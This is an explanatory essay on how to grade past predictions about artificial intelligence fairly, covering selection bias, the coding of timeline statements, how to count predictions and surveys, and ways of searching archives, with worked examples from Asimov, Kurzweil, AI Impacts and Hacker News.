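# How to grade past predictions about artificial intelligence fairly: finding and counting the whole record

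## Why a hit rate depends on what is counted

Researchers, executives and journalists have made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field took shape in the 1950s. Many of these concern human-level AI, roughly a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Others concern chess, translation, medicine, employment, or the harm that advanced systems might do. Many of the predictions can now be graded, because the named date has passed or events settled the matter sooner. In principle, someone could count how many came true. People do cite the record, usually when they argue about how far to trust the forecasts of their own day, but they rarely count anything. They quote a few memorable cases, and could have reached another conclusion by choosing different ones.

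Writers disagree about whether AI forecasts have been hype. A common conclusion is that they always have been. An article in Mind Matters (2024) says AI enthusiasts have a "long and inglorious history of overpromising and underdelivering", and begins by quoting two founders of the field. Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight. Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the people who took AI seriously a decade ago. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions)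 all expected slower progress than occurred, and that only the heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress.

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, the main theme of the twentieth-century story is "disappointment", while in the 2010s the surprises were that AI did better than expected. The verdict therefore depends largely on which decade is counted, and the choice of people can settle it. A critic who looks no further than Simon and Minsky will find hype, while an admirer who starts from those who bet their careers on AI around 2015 will find foresight.

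On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the weight of an example depends on how the speaker found it. He had met the argument that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. He found this absurd, but then recalled an argument of the same form from his own side that he had liked. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen, so perhaps those who dismiss dangerous AI are wrong as well. If the speaker went looking for a case that suited him, the listener learns only that at least one such case exists, which was never in doubt, whereas a case drawn at random from all the times people worried should change the listener's view slightly.

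### The terms

For grading purposes, a prediction is a statement about the future that later events could show to be right or wrong. The denominator is the whole body of such statements, against which we count the correct ones. A hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of graded predictions in a stated set. We can learn little from it about anything outside that set.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scoreboard that, despite its title, covers only the "loudest" predictions. In early September 2026 it listed eleven, of which five had reached a verdict and one had come true (that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025). The resulting hit rate of 20% applies only to predictions that the site's editors consider loud. The scoreboard has no sampling frame, which is a list of people, texts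 or questions, fixed before grading, from which the grader draws. Graders who start from the same frame should end up with much the same predictions, but they probably won't if each collects whatever seems loud. A frame can also change the verdict. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a survey that asked experts about 32 specific milestones, and sums up the results as "just right", rather than hype or underestimation.

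Two biases distort a set that has no such frame. Publication bias affects which predictions enter the record, because people are more likely to state some opinions in public than others. Survivorship bias arises afterwards, from judging all the recorded predictions by the ones people still quote.

People complained about selective counting long before AI. Bacon's *Of Prophecies* explains the credit that prophecies enjoy partly by the fact that "men mark when they hit, and never mark when they miss". It adds that people invented most prophecies after the event, which is a reason to check the date of a quotation. His *Novum organum scientiarum* borrows Cicero's story of Diagoras the atheist. Someone showed Diagoras temple pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and he asked where he might see the pictures of those who had made vows and drowned. Bacon worried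 that people remember the hits, but in arguments about AI the misses are at least as popular, so the bias can run in either direction.

A hit rate is easier to judge against a baseline, which is the score that a simple rule, or the common opinion of the time, would have reached on the same predictions. In 1884 the American forecaster J. P. Finley reported that more than 97% of his tornado predictions had been correct; a critic, Gilbert of the Geological Survey, credited him with 23%. Most of Finley's correct forecasts were of no tornado, and tornadoes are so rare that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every day would also have scored very well. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* puts his improvement over random chance at 36%. Similarly, someone who in 1960 answered "not within twenty years" to every forecast of human-level AI would have a perfect record, even if they knew nothing about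 computers.

### The arithmetic of selective memory

A single formula covers most of what follows. Suppose that a share p of all predictions comes true, and that a correct prediction reaches the person counting with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Here, "remembering" a prediction includes every step needed for it to reach that person: someone said it aloud, a copy survived, and somebody found the copy and thought it worth repeating.

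Out of N predictions, pN are hits, and people remember paN of them. The other (1 − p)N are misses, and people remember (1 − p)bN of those. Dividing the remembered hits by everything remembered, N cancels and leaves

remembered hit rate = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, that is, hits per miss:

remembered odds = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Selective memory therefore multiplies the true odds by a/b. Take 1,000 predictions of which 10% are right, and let three people remember them differently.

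| | All predictions | Half the hits, 5% of the misses | 5% of the hits, half the misses | 5% of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Misses | 900 | 45 | 450 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 53% | 1% | 10% |

The true record has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 9, a hit rate of about 53%, and dividing them by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1%. Both people quote real predictions and grade them all correctly, but their hit rates differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

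The person in the last column has lost 95% of the record and still gets the right answer, apart from the noise that comes with a small sample. A fair grader can therefore work from part of the record, as long as right and wrong predictions had the same chance of being included. The predictions someone comes across in a lifetime of reading may not meet that condition, but a random draw from a sampling frame can.

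In principle, dividing the remembered odds by a/b gives the true odds. The Ledger's one hit in five is odds of 1 to 4. If its editors were twice as likely to log a miss as a hit, the true odds are 1 to 2 and the hit rate is 33%. If they were twice as likely to log a hit, the true odds are 1 to 8 and the rate is 11%. (With only five verdicts, chance alone could produce a spread that wide.) One cannot tell from the scoreboard which correction is right, because a list of remembered predictions contains no information about the forgotten ones.

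The correction becomes impossible when a is zero. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* holds 34 entries, 20 of them closed, and all 20 carry the verdict "incorrect". The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* names Patrick Grady as the archive's creator and quotes its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication". But under the entry rule in *Methodology & scope*, a prediction whose date has passed qualifies only if events have publicly falsified it or the person who made it has retracted it. This rule sets a at zero, so the remembered hit rate is zero whether forecasters were right 1% of the time or 90%. The archive is usable as a collection of misses, as its title indicates, but its 0 out of 20 is not a track record.

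To measure a and b, one needs a list of all hits and misses, compiled independently of what later became famous. AI forecasting mostly lacks such a list, but American drug regulation has one, because companies must register in advance the trials they intend to use for approval. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, took 105 antidepressant trials from the regulator's files. The regulator had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, so a was 0.98, b was 0.48, and the odds of a positive result roughly doubled. Selective publication alone raised the share of positive results from 50% to 68%.

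Ten of the 25 negative trials that were published appeared as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. This raised the share of published trials that appeared positive to 81%. Only four of the 77 published trials were unambiguously reported as showing that the drug had done no better than placebo. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones. A reader who came across trials in proportion to their citations would therefore see roughly twelve apparently positive results for every negative one, even though the evidence was almost evenly split. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier comparison of 74 of the same trials, which found that 94% were positive in the journals, against 51% in the regulator's files.

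The analogy with forecasting is limited because a drug company knows a trial's result before deciding whether to publish, while a forecaster speaks before anyone knows the outcome. Selection among forecasts must therefore happen either later, when people choose what to quote, or indirectly, through some feature of the prediction that tends to go with being wrong, most obviously an early date.

### Where predictions go missing

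A prediction can be lost or misjudged at four steps between a person's private opinion and a published hit rate. The person may never state the opinion, the statement may not be preserved or found again, someone may record it wrongly, or someone may grade it badly or too early. The formula covers losses at the first two steps because they affect a and b. Errors at the last two steps turn hits into misses or misses into hits, and estimating a/b does not correct them.

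Views that were never published are the hardest part of the record to recover, and they probably lean towards later dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to reach print more often than late ones. People who expect human-level AI within a decade worry about it more and so talk about it more, and publishers like an alarming claim. If ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will have reason to mention it. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimates that this bias shifts the median date by less than ten years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timeline.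 He thinks it possible that most early researchers were more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and had less reason to write about timelines.

Leaving out sceptics who stayed silent can lower or raise the hit rate, depending on what happened afterwards. As long as human-level AI had not arrived, these sceptics were right, and leaving them out made the field look worse than it was. The omission makes the record look better than it was when progress outruns expectations, because the people who quietly assumed "not in my lifetime" were wrong.

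A search can still miss statements that people did make. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts, a collection closely related to the Armstrong–Sotala dataset, and warned that most of them had been easy for the searchers to find. The searchers had ties to one circle of futurists, which also produced many of the forecasts. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found a fairly different set. The collection is a convenience sample, meaning that the predictions were gathered because they were easy to reach, and its a and b are unknown.

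People can miscode a prediction even when they have the source document in front of them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. AI Impacts points out that an early version of the dataset listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Kapor had made a reverse prediction, a statement that something will not happen by a given date, which is just as gradable. One of the two men will be right and the other wrong, but a list with only Kurzweil on it will show just one hit or one miss.

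Quotations can also be inaccurate or disputed. The column in Communications of the ACM attributes to Simon a prediction of superhuman intelligence "within a decade", but Simon wrote twenty years and was describing what work machines would be able to do. Minsky denied ever making the three-to-eight-year prediction, as Muehlhauser documents, but both the Mind Matters article and Grady's archive attribute it to him.

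Grading requires judgement even when the wording is not in dispute. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists grew. That number is a fair test of his advice about training but a poor test of his claim about performance, which requires comparing diagnoses, so a grader could defensibly split the sentence in two. Grady's archive closes a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng as a failure in 2021, although Ng named no year and spoke only of automating certain tasks "either now or in the near future". The old fear of coffee may also be misclassified. As Alexander notes, people feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who organised in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution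 and the French Revolution.

Timing also distorts a hit rate, because hits and misses are not settled at the same time. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true at any point before the deadline, but it cannot fail until the deadline has passed. Anyone who grades a batch of such predictions halfway through can therefore find hits but no misses. The bias is reversed for predictions that something will not happen by 2030, which can fail early but cannot succeed until the deadline has passed.

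## What counts as one prediction

Before anyone can count predictions, someone has to turn sentences from books, interviews and questionnaires into entries on a list. This takes judgment, and two careful people can do it differently even when they share a sampling frame.

### Four types

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future, so that anyone who comes to believe it must expect something different. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) links the idea to falsifiability. Under either definition, a prediction doesn't need a date. "Nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine" and "if A happens, B will follow" both qualify.

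Both papers sort predictions about AI into four types. A timeline or outcome prediction gives a date for a milestone, such as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000. A scenario is a conditional prediction, for example that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. A plan is also conditional, but on someone carrying out a particular project, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Issues and metastatements are claims about obstacles to AI or about the field as a whole, including claims that AI is impossible. The physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody will build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology is a claim of this type.

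Only timelines can be checked on a set date. A scenario or a plan can be checked only after someone meets its condition, and nobody can check Deutsch's claim until someone builds the kind of AI he meant. Of the 257 predictions Armstrong and Sotala worked with, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. A hit rate for those 95 leaves out the other 162, which may have fared better or worse. Armstrong and colleagues call the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI research "very prescient", but a list of arrival dates would omit it.

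### Extracting a testable claim

A person coding predictions can copy some of them out as written, such as Ray Kurzweil's statement that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" in 2040 takes more effort, because the coder has to read his paper to find out what would count as an Omega point.

Philosophical arguments are harder to turn into testable predictions. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to "there is no proof of this sentence" within the machine's formal system. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this puts no limit on what an intelligent machine could do, so it is unclear how anyone would test Lucas's claim. They replace it with a weaker one, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs.

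The replacement can change the score. A grader who enters Lucas under "AI is impossible" will mark him wrong when human-level AI arrives, while one who enters the weaker claim may mark him right about the same machine. Armstrong and Sotala accept that an author may reject the extracted claim, but they defend the practice by arguing that the intuitions behind an argument can support the extracted claim as well as the original conclusion. This seems reasonable for getting testable claims out of the literature, but less so for a track record, because Lucas would get credit for a claim that somebody else wrote.

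Armstrong and Sotala recognize that extracting a prediction can distort it, and recall that the first stratagems in Schopenhauer's *The Art of Always Being Right* are to stretch an opponent's claim and to narrow one's own. Extraction often narrows a claim, and a narrower claim rules out fewer futures, so it is more likely to come true. For instance, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still beat every human in every situation a human would ever meet, so the result doesn't rule out AI, even though it may sound as if it does.

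Recent forecasts raise the same difficulty. A reader of jessicata's list, *2025 in AI predictions*, objected that one forecast meant only that AI would do tasks a Nobel Prize winner could finish in hours or days, perhaps weeks. Nobel-level discoveries take years, so a grader who looked for those would be testing a different claim.

A coder can limit the damage by keeping the author's words next to the extracted claim and by writing the extract before looking up what happened. Hiding the author's name would also help. Armstrong and Sotala suggest this for judging non-experts. Where it is impossible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would seem more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

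### Turning words into years

Forecasters state their predictions as ranges, probabilities, deadlines and round numbers, so anyone comparing the predictions has to convert them to a common form. Armstrong reduced every timeline to a single "median" year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's prediction. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one by some date, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. He made judgement calls on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

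AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, instead records up to two dates for each statement. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commissioned the collection when it was called the Singularity Institute.) The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year for which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year for which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. The statement "AI will arrive in about 2045" gets 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gets a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY.

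Here are five invented statements, all made in 2020, under both systems. AI Impacts gives no worked example for a range or for superintelligence, so those two rows are based on its definitions.

| Statement | Armstrong's "median" | maxIY | minPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human-level AI will come in about 100 years" | 2120 | 2120 | 2120 |
| "Human-level AI will come within about 100 years" | 2070 | none | 2120 |
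| "Human-level AI will come between 2040 and 2075" | 2057 | 2040 | 2075 |
| "There will be no human-level AI by 2080" | none | 2080 | none |
| "Superintelligent AI will exist by 2120" | 2120 | none | 2120 |

The first two statements differ by one word. If the coder reads "within about 100 years" as a range from 2020 to 2120, the midpoint is 2070, fifty years before the date for "in about 100 years". AI Impacts remarks that the two speakers probably don't mean such different things. The last row is also odd, because a bolder claim with the same deadline gets the later date.

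Armstrong's number is an estimate of when the speaker expected AI, whereas minPY and maxIY record what the speaker is committed to. A grader usually needs the commitment. The second speaker has until 2120, and a grader who took 2070 as the deadline would record a miss fifty years too early. But a commitment can be a poor guide to what someone believed. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. The statement gets a minPY of 3000, although the speaker presumably thought AI likely long before that. Someone who expects AI by 2020 and is asked "will there be AI in 2060?" will also answer yes, and the record will show 2060.

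The choice matters less for the collection as a whole than it does in these cases. Across the 65 entries in the edited version, the median is 2030 under Armstrong's rule, 2033 for maxIY and 2037 for minPY. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* puts the median "somewhere in the 2030s, depending on how you count". The choice affects a hit rate more, because a few years can determine whether an entry is due.

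In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published a copy of the data without his own estimates and asked others to decide on their criteria and then recode it. He had also counted his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer stood by it. Counting retracted predictions is right, because a forecaster who could withdraw entries would withdraw the embarrassing ones.

### Reverse predictions

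Armstrong's rule assigns no year to the fourth statement in the table, because its speaker never says when AI will come. A coder who works only with arrival dates will therefore tend to drop reverse predictions. For the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, the early dataset includes Kurzweil's reply but omits the prediction he was answering. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the formal prediction was Kapor's: "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test."

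Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as human as two of the three humans. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Kurzweil's entry is a minPY of 2029, and Kapor's is a maxIY of 2029.

The early dataset also held several estimates of exactly 70 years. AI Impacts traced them to a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The compilers recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction and left out the others. This may be the group that the magazine IEEE Spectrum questioned in 2008 about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition. *The Singularity* (2008), a blogger's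 summary of that issue, names ten respondents, three of whom expected it within 70 years.

Whether or not this is the same group, the numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the other seven all predicted that it would not happen by 2078. If it does happen by then, three out of three predictions on the one-sided list are right, compared with three out of ten on the full list. If it doesn't, the counts are none out of three and seven out of ten. The questioner also chose the dates on the one-sided list. If the magazine had asked about 40 years, the dataset would have contained estimates of 40 years, whatever the respondents expected.

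Reverse predictions can also be as easy to get right as Finley's forecasts of no tornado. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and attributes it to Caplan taking the other side of other people's bad bets and making mostly very conservative predictions. If a coder added the opposite of every prediction on a list, exactly half the entries would come true whatever happened. A coder should therefore enter only the reverse predictions that people actually made, and report separate hit rates for "it will" and "it won't".

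### Conditions and vague words

For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked several people when we would have computers as capable as the brain. The economist Robin Hanson answered that it would happen within a century or so if we manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if not. A coder who keeps only one half of his answer and takes the midpoint would get 2067 from the first half or 2317 from the second.

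It is better to enter the two halves separately, each with its condition. If nobody manages brain emulation, the first half should count as void, neither a hit nor a miss. A miss would punish Hanson for stating his assumptions, but a hit would be worse, because forecasters could then collect hits by choosing conditions that nobody will ever meet. This holds even though, in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Hanson's two conditions cover every possibility, so his whole answer also commits him, unconditionally, to a date of about 2417.

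Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017) collected other people's answers, which varied widely in precision. Kurzweil named 2029. Gary Marcus said 20 to 50 years, which comes to 2052 under Armstrong's rule, or a maxIY of 2037 and a minPY of 2067. Nick Bostrom said "within a small number of decades", and Schmidhuber said "soon". A coder can use Bostrom's phrase if they have decided beforehand how many decades count as a small number, but they can't use "soon", at least until so much time has passed that nobody would defend the prediction.

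A date given for one prediction does not automatically apply to others in the same text. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes an early talk in which Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no year for this. In the same talk, he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Applying that deadline to human-level AI would mark him wrong for a prediction he did not make.

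Luu did not score predictions that were too vague, which included most of the futurist Alvin Toffler's. Vague predictions should stay on the list, marked as having no testable date. Many of the futurists Luu examined later claimed credit for anything that loosely resembled what they had said. A reader can discount such claims only if the list shows how much of a person's output was too vague to be proved wrong.

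### One person, one statement or one source

People often repeat their predictions, and so does the press. AI Impacts removed entries that appeared to be the same data from different sources, as well as predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Kurzweil named 2029 in his 2002 bet and again in 2017, so both statements could stay under this rule. There is a case for keeping both, because by 2017 he had fifteen more years of evidence and could have changed his mind. But if he turns out to be wrong, keeping both would mean counting much the same mistake twice.

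When someone changes the date of a prediction, the new date should count as a new prediction, and the old one should stay on the list. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years we would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year, and by 2016 he was giving 2029. A list that kept only his latest view would erase the failed date. If someone repeats a prediction without changing it, the grader should add a note to the existing entry.

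Surveys cause the largest disagreements about how many predictions to count. Armstrong entered each survey as one prediction, that of its median expert. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* wondered whether this discarded valuable data. AI Impacts removed the survey summaries from its version of the collection and analysed surveys separately. If it had entered every respondent instead, Donald Michie's 1970s survey of 67 researchers would have outnumbered all 65 individual statements in the collection. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, ranging from individual statements to larger surveys.

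The hit rate depends on what counts as one prediction, as an invented record shows. A futurist publishes a book with six dated predictions, all wrong. Three engineers answer a yes-or-no question for a magazine, two of them correctly. In a survey, 40 researchers answer the same question, 30 of them correctly.

| Way of counting | Entries | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By statement, with the survey as one entry | 10 | 3 | 30% |
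| By source, each with equal weight | 3 | 1.42 | 47% |
| By statement, with every survey answer | 49 | 32 | 65% |
| By person, with the futurist's six misses as one | 44 | 32 | 73% |

Each of these figures is correct, but they measure different things. Counting by person shows how far to trust a person picked at random from this record. Counting by source comes closer to what a reader finds by picking up one publication at a time. The 30% figure gives 40 researchers the same weight as one sentence in the futurist's book, which is hard to justify except as a way to keep a survey from outweighing everything else.

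The two highest figures are also weaker evidence than they look. All 43 people who replied to the magazine or the survey answered one question about one event, so they tended to be right or wrong together. If the correctness of any two answers has a correlation of r, n answers carry about as much information about general accuracy as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Even with a modest r of 0.2, the 43 answers are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The futurist's six failures concern six different questions, so they may be better evidence about forecasting in general, although they cover only one person's forecasts.

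## How to search archives for forgotten predictions

After deciding what counts as a prediction, a searcher has to choose where to look. One way is to choose some people and read everything they wrote. Another is to choose publications, such as a journal or a conference's proceedings, and read every issue or volume. A third is to choose a range of years and search archives covering those years for words that predictions tend to contain. Each of these sampling frames misses predictions that another would include.

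### Starting from people

A list of names suits questions about a type of forecaster, such as science-fiction writers or the heads of AI companies. It is of little use for studying a whole field, because a researcher who made one offhand prediction in 1972 won't be on a list of notable forecasters. A worse problem is that the person who draws up the list has usually heard how some of the forecasters' predictions turned out.

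Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, met this problem while arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction, and had warned against choosing those who became famous by being right. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky therefore looked for people who had predicted technology, had probably given it some thought, and were famous for something other than being right. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

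Karnofsky looked briefly at a couple of articles about the three men's predictions before going ahead. He says he has not done the same with anyone else and discarded the result. This matters because someone with a thesis to defend could check several trios and keep the one that best supports it. The choice still isn't fully independent of the men's predictions, because Clarke is famous partly for one of his, a 1945 article proposing communications satellites.

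Karnofsky hired a consultancy, Arb Research, which spent about eight weeks on the job. Arb gathered digital copies of as much of the three writers' nonfiction as it could and left out their fiction. The resulting 475 files cover about a third of the nonfiction. The researchers found predictions by searching the text for certain forms of words and by reading, and they worked with contractors to score them. They also offered critics five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded Arb to change.

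For each prediction, Arb recorded how far ahead it looked and whether it had come true. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also separated claims about what technology could do from claims about its effects on the economy or culture, and dropped anything that had no bearing on technology. Finally, the scorers rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

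| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Most people knew it at the time |
| 2 | Experts of the day broadly agreed on it |
| 3 | A guess, but one that followed an existing trend |
| 4 | Went further than the trend, or gave surprising detail |
| 5 | Foresaw something that no trend pointed to |

Karnofsky's summary covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Each entry below lists how many predictions were right, wrong and ambiguous, followed by the hit rate, which excludes the ambiguous ones.

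| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 23, 29, 14 (44%) | 129, 148, 48 (47%) | 19, 41, 7 (32%) |
| Technology only | 11, 4, 8 (73%) | 85, 82, 29 (51%) | 14, 20, 6 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10, 11, 7 (48%) | 14, 10, 4 (58%) | 1, 16, 1 (6%) |
| Technology, difficulty 4 or 5, definite date | 5, 1, 4 (83%) | 6, 5, 2 (55%) | 0, 1, 1 (0%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and Arb marked this as right. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were about things like the absence of time travel, while his wrong ones tended to be outlandish claims about space.

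In Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the writers neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky calls their record "fine" but admits he has no clear benchmark for it. On the full list, with 52 graded predictions for Asimov and 60 for Heinlein, Asimov leads by about 13 percentage points, which chance alone could easily produce. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. But to rate difficulty, the scorers had to guess, decades later, what people had once found obvious. Arb lowered the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's predictions about satellite communications to 3, which removed it from the difficult group, and Karnofsky disagreed.

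The larger uncertainty arises because Arb read only the third of Asimov's nonfiction that it could get in digital form, which is not a random third. People may be more inclined to scan and repost an old essay if it now looks prophetic or ridiculous. Suppose the other two-thirds contains predictions at the same density, and 30% of them were right. Asimov's overall hit rate would then be 35% instead of 44%. If all the unread predictions were wrong, it would be 15%, and if all were right, it would be 81%.

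Dan Luu also started from a list he had not made himself, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six of them. He could not easily find predictions by two, and another two were not notable enough. Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly for dates too far in the future, and John Zerzan seemed to be calling for change more than predicting it. Luu read one or two sources for most of the others.

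| Predictor | What Luu used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 right (7%) |
| Jacque Fresco | A 1969 book | Mostly too far ahead; none right among those due |
| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | Too few to rate; none right |
| Michio Kaku | Part of a 1997 book | 3% |
| John Naisbitt | Part of *Megatrends* | Too vague to score; one concrete prediction, wrong |
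| Gerard K. O'Neill | Two books from the early 1980s | Mostly about 2081; roughly 0% of those due |
| Patrick Dixon | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | Too vague to score |

Nobody on the list did well, so Luu added some good predictors from memory for comparison. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 for predictions from 2004, and Bryan Caplan won 23 bets out of 23 by his own count. Luu also praised the foresight of 1990s Microsoft memos by Bill Gates and others, but they contained no dated predictions that he could score.

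Luu acknowledges that choosing from memory can introduce quite a few biases. He defends choosing Yegge on the grounds that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, so the choice did not simply reward an old lucky streak. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the later predictions. Luu concludes that accurate predictors know their subjects deeply and that the futurists mostly did not. However, the low-scoring futurists came from a list that someone else made, while Luu picked the good predictors himself because they had been accurate.

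Choosing the people independently also doesn't guarantee a fair sample of each person's predictions. The Wikipedia list that Luu used for Kurzweil left out his correct 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000 and his incorrect 2001 prediction about life expectancy. Luu also graded more strictly than Arb, so the gap between Luu's 7% and Arb's 44% doesn't show that novelists predict better than futurists.

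### Starting from publications

Reading every issue of a publication turns up predictions by people whom nobody would have thought to put on a list. It misses anything the editors rejected, along with talks, letters and interviews that appeared elsewhere. Most articles contain no predictions, so a human reader spends a long time finding a few.

Some publications list and grade their own predictions, which makes the whole record easy to find. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, or 59% if partial hits are left out, as Karnofsky does with ambiguous predictions. The count includes every prediction, but the report's writers grade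 their own work, and they choose predictions knowing that they will have to grade them a year later, which most people who speculated about thinking machines in 1960 did not expect to do.

Software has made it practical to read much larger runs of an archive. For *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) collected every front page of the technology forum Hacker News from December 2015, which came to 930 articles (30 a day for 31 days) with their comment threads. He processed them with OpenAI's GPT 5.1 Thinking model, which took about an hour and cost about $58. The front pages are an excellent sampling frame because they were set before anyone knew which threads, such as the one about the founding of OpenAI, would matter later.

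The extraction is less suitable for calculating a hit rate. For each thread, Karpathy prompted the model to find out what had happened since, pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and grade individual commenters. The model therefore selected comments with the outcome already available, and a cautious prediction that turned out more or less right is unlikely to be picked for either category. The output also consists of grades for people, which don't show how many predictions the threads contained.

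By late November 2026, HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) had archived 670 prediction threads from Hacker News, going back to 2008, and extracted 14,035 forecasts. It had graded 5,807 of them, and 41% of those "came true cleanly". The collection may include nearly all the forecasts made in threads devoted to prediction, but it doesn't include "every Hacker News prediction", as the site advertises, because people also make predictions in ordinary discussions. The forecasts also differ greatly in difficulty. On 12 November 2026, someone predicted that Anthropic would probably go public that month, and it did so a week later. A grader using such a collection should report hit rates by horizon, so that forecasts like this one aren't pooled with forecasts made ten years ahead.

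Newspapers can do the same with their own back issues. The Economist has used AI to test the accuracy of forecasts in its editorials.

### Starting from a period

A searcher can collect the predictions made in a given period or the predictions about it. Some predictions made in 2015 will not be due for decades, but predictions about 2025 all fall due together, which avoids the distortion that arises when correct predictions can be settled before wrong ones. jessicata's list was compiled the second way. It includes a prediction from @chatgpt21, an account that hardly anyone would have put on a list of notable forecasters. The account predicted that an AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. jessicata marked the prediction false, giving the highest score as 37.2%.

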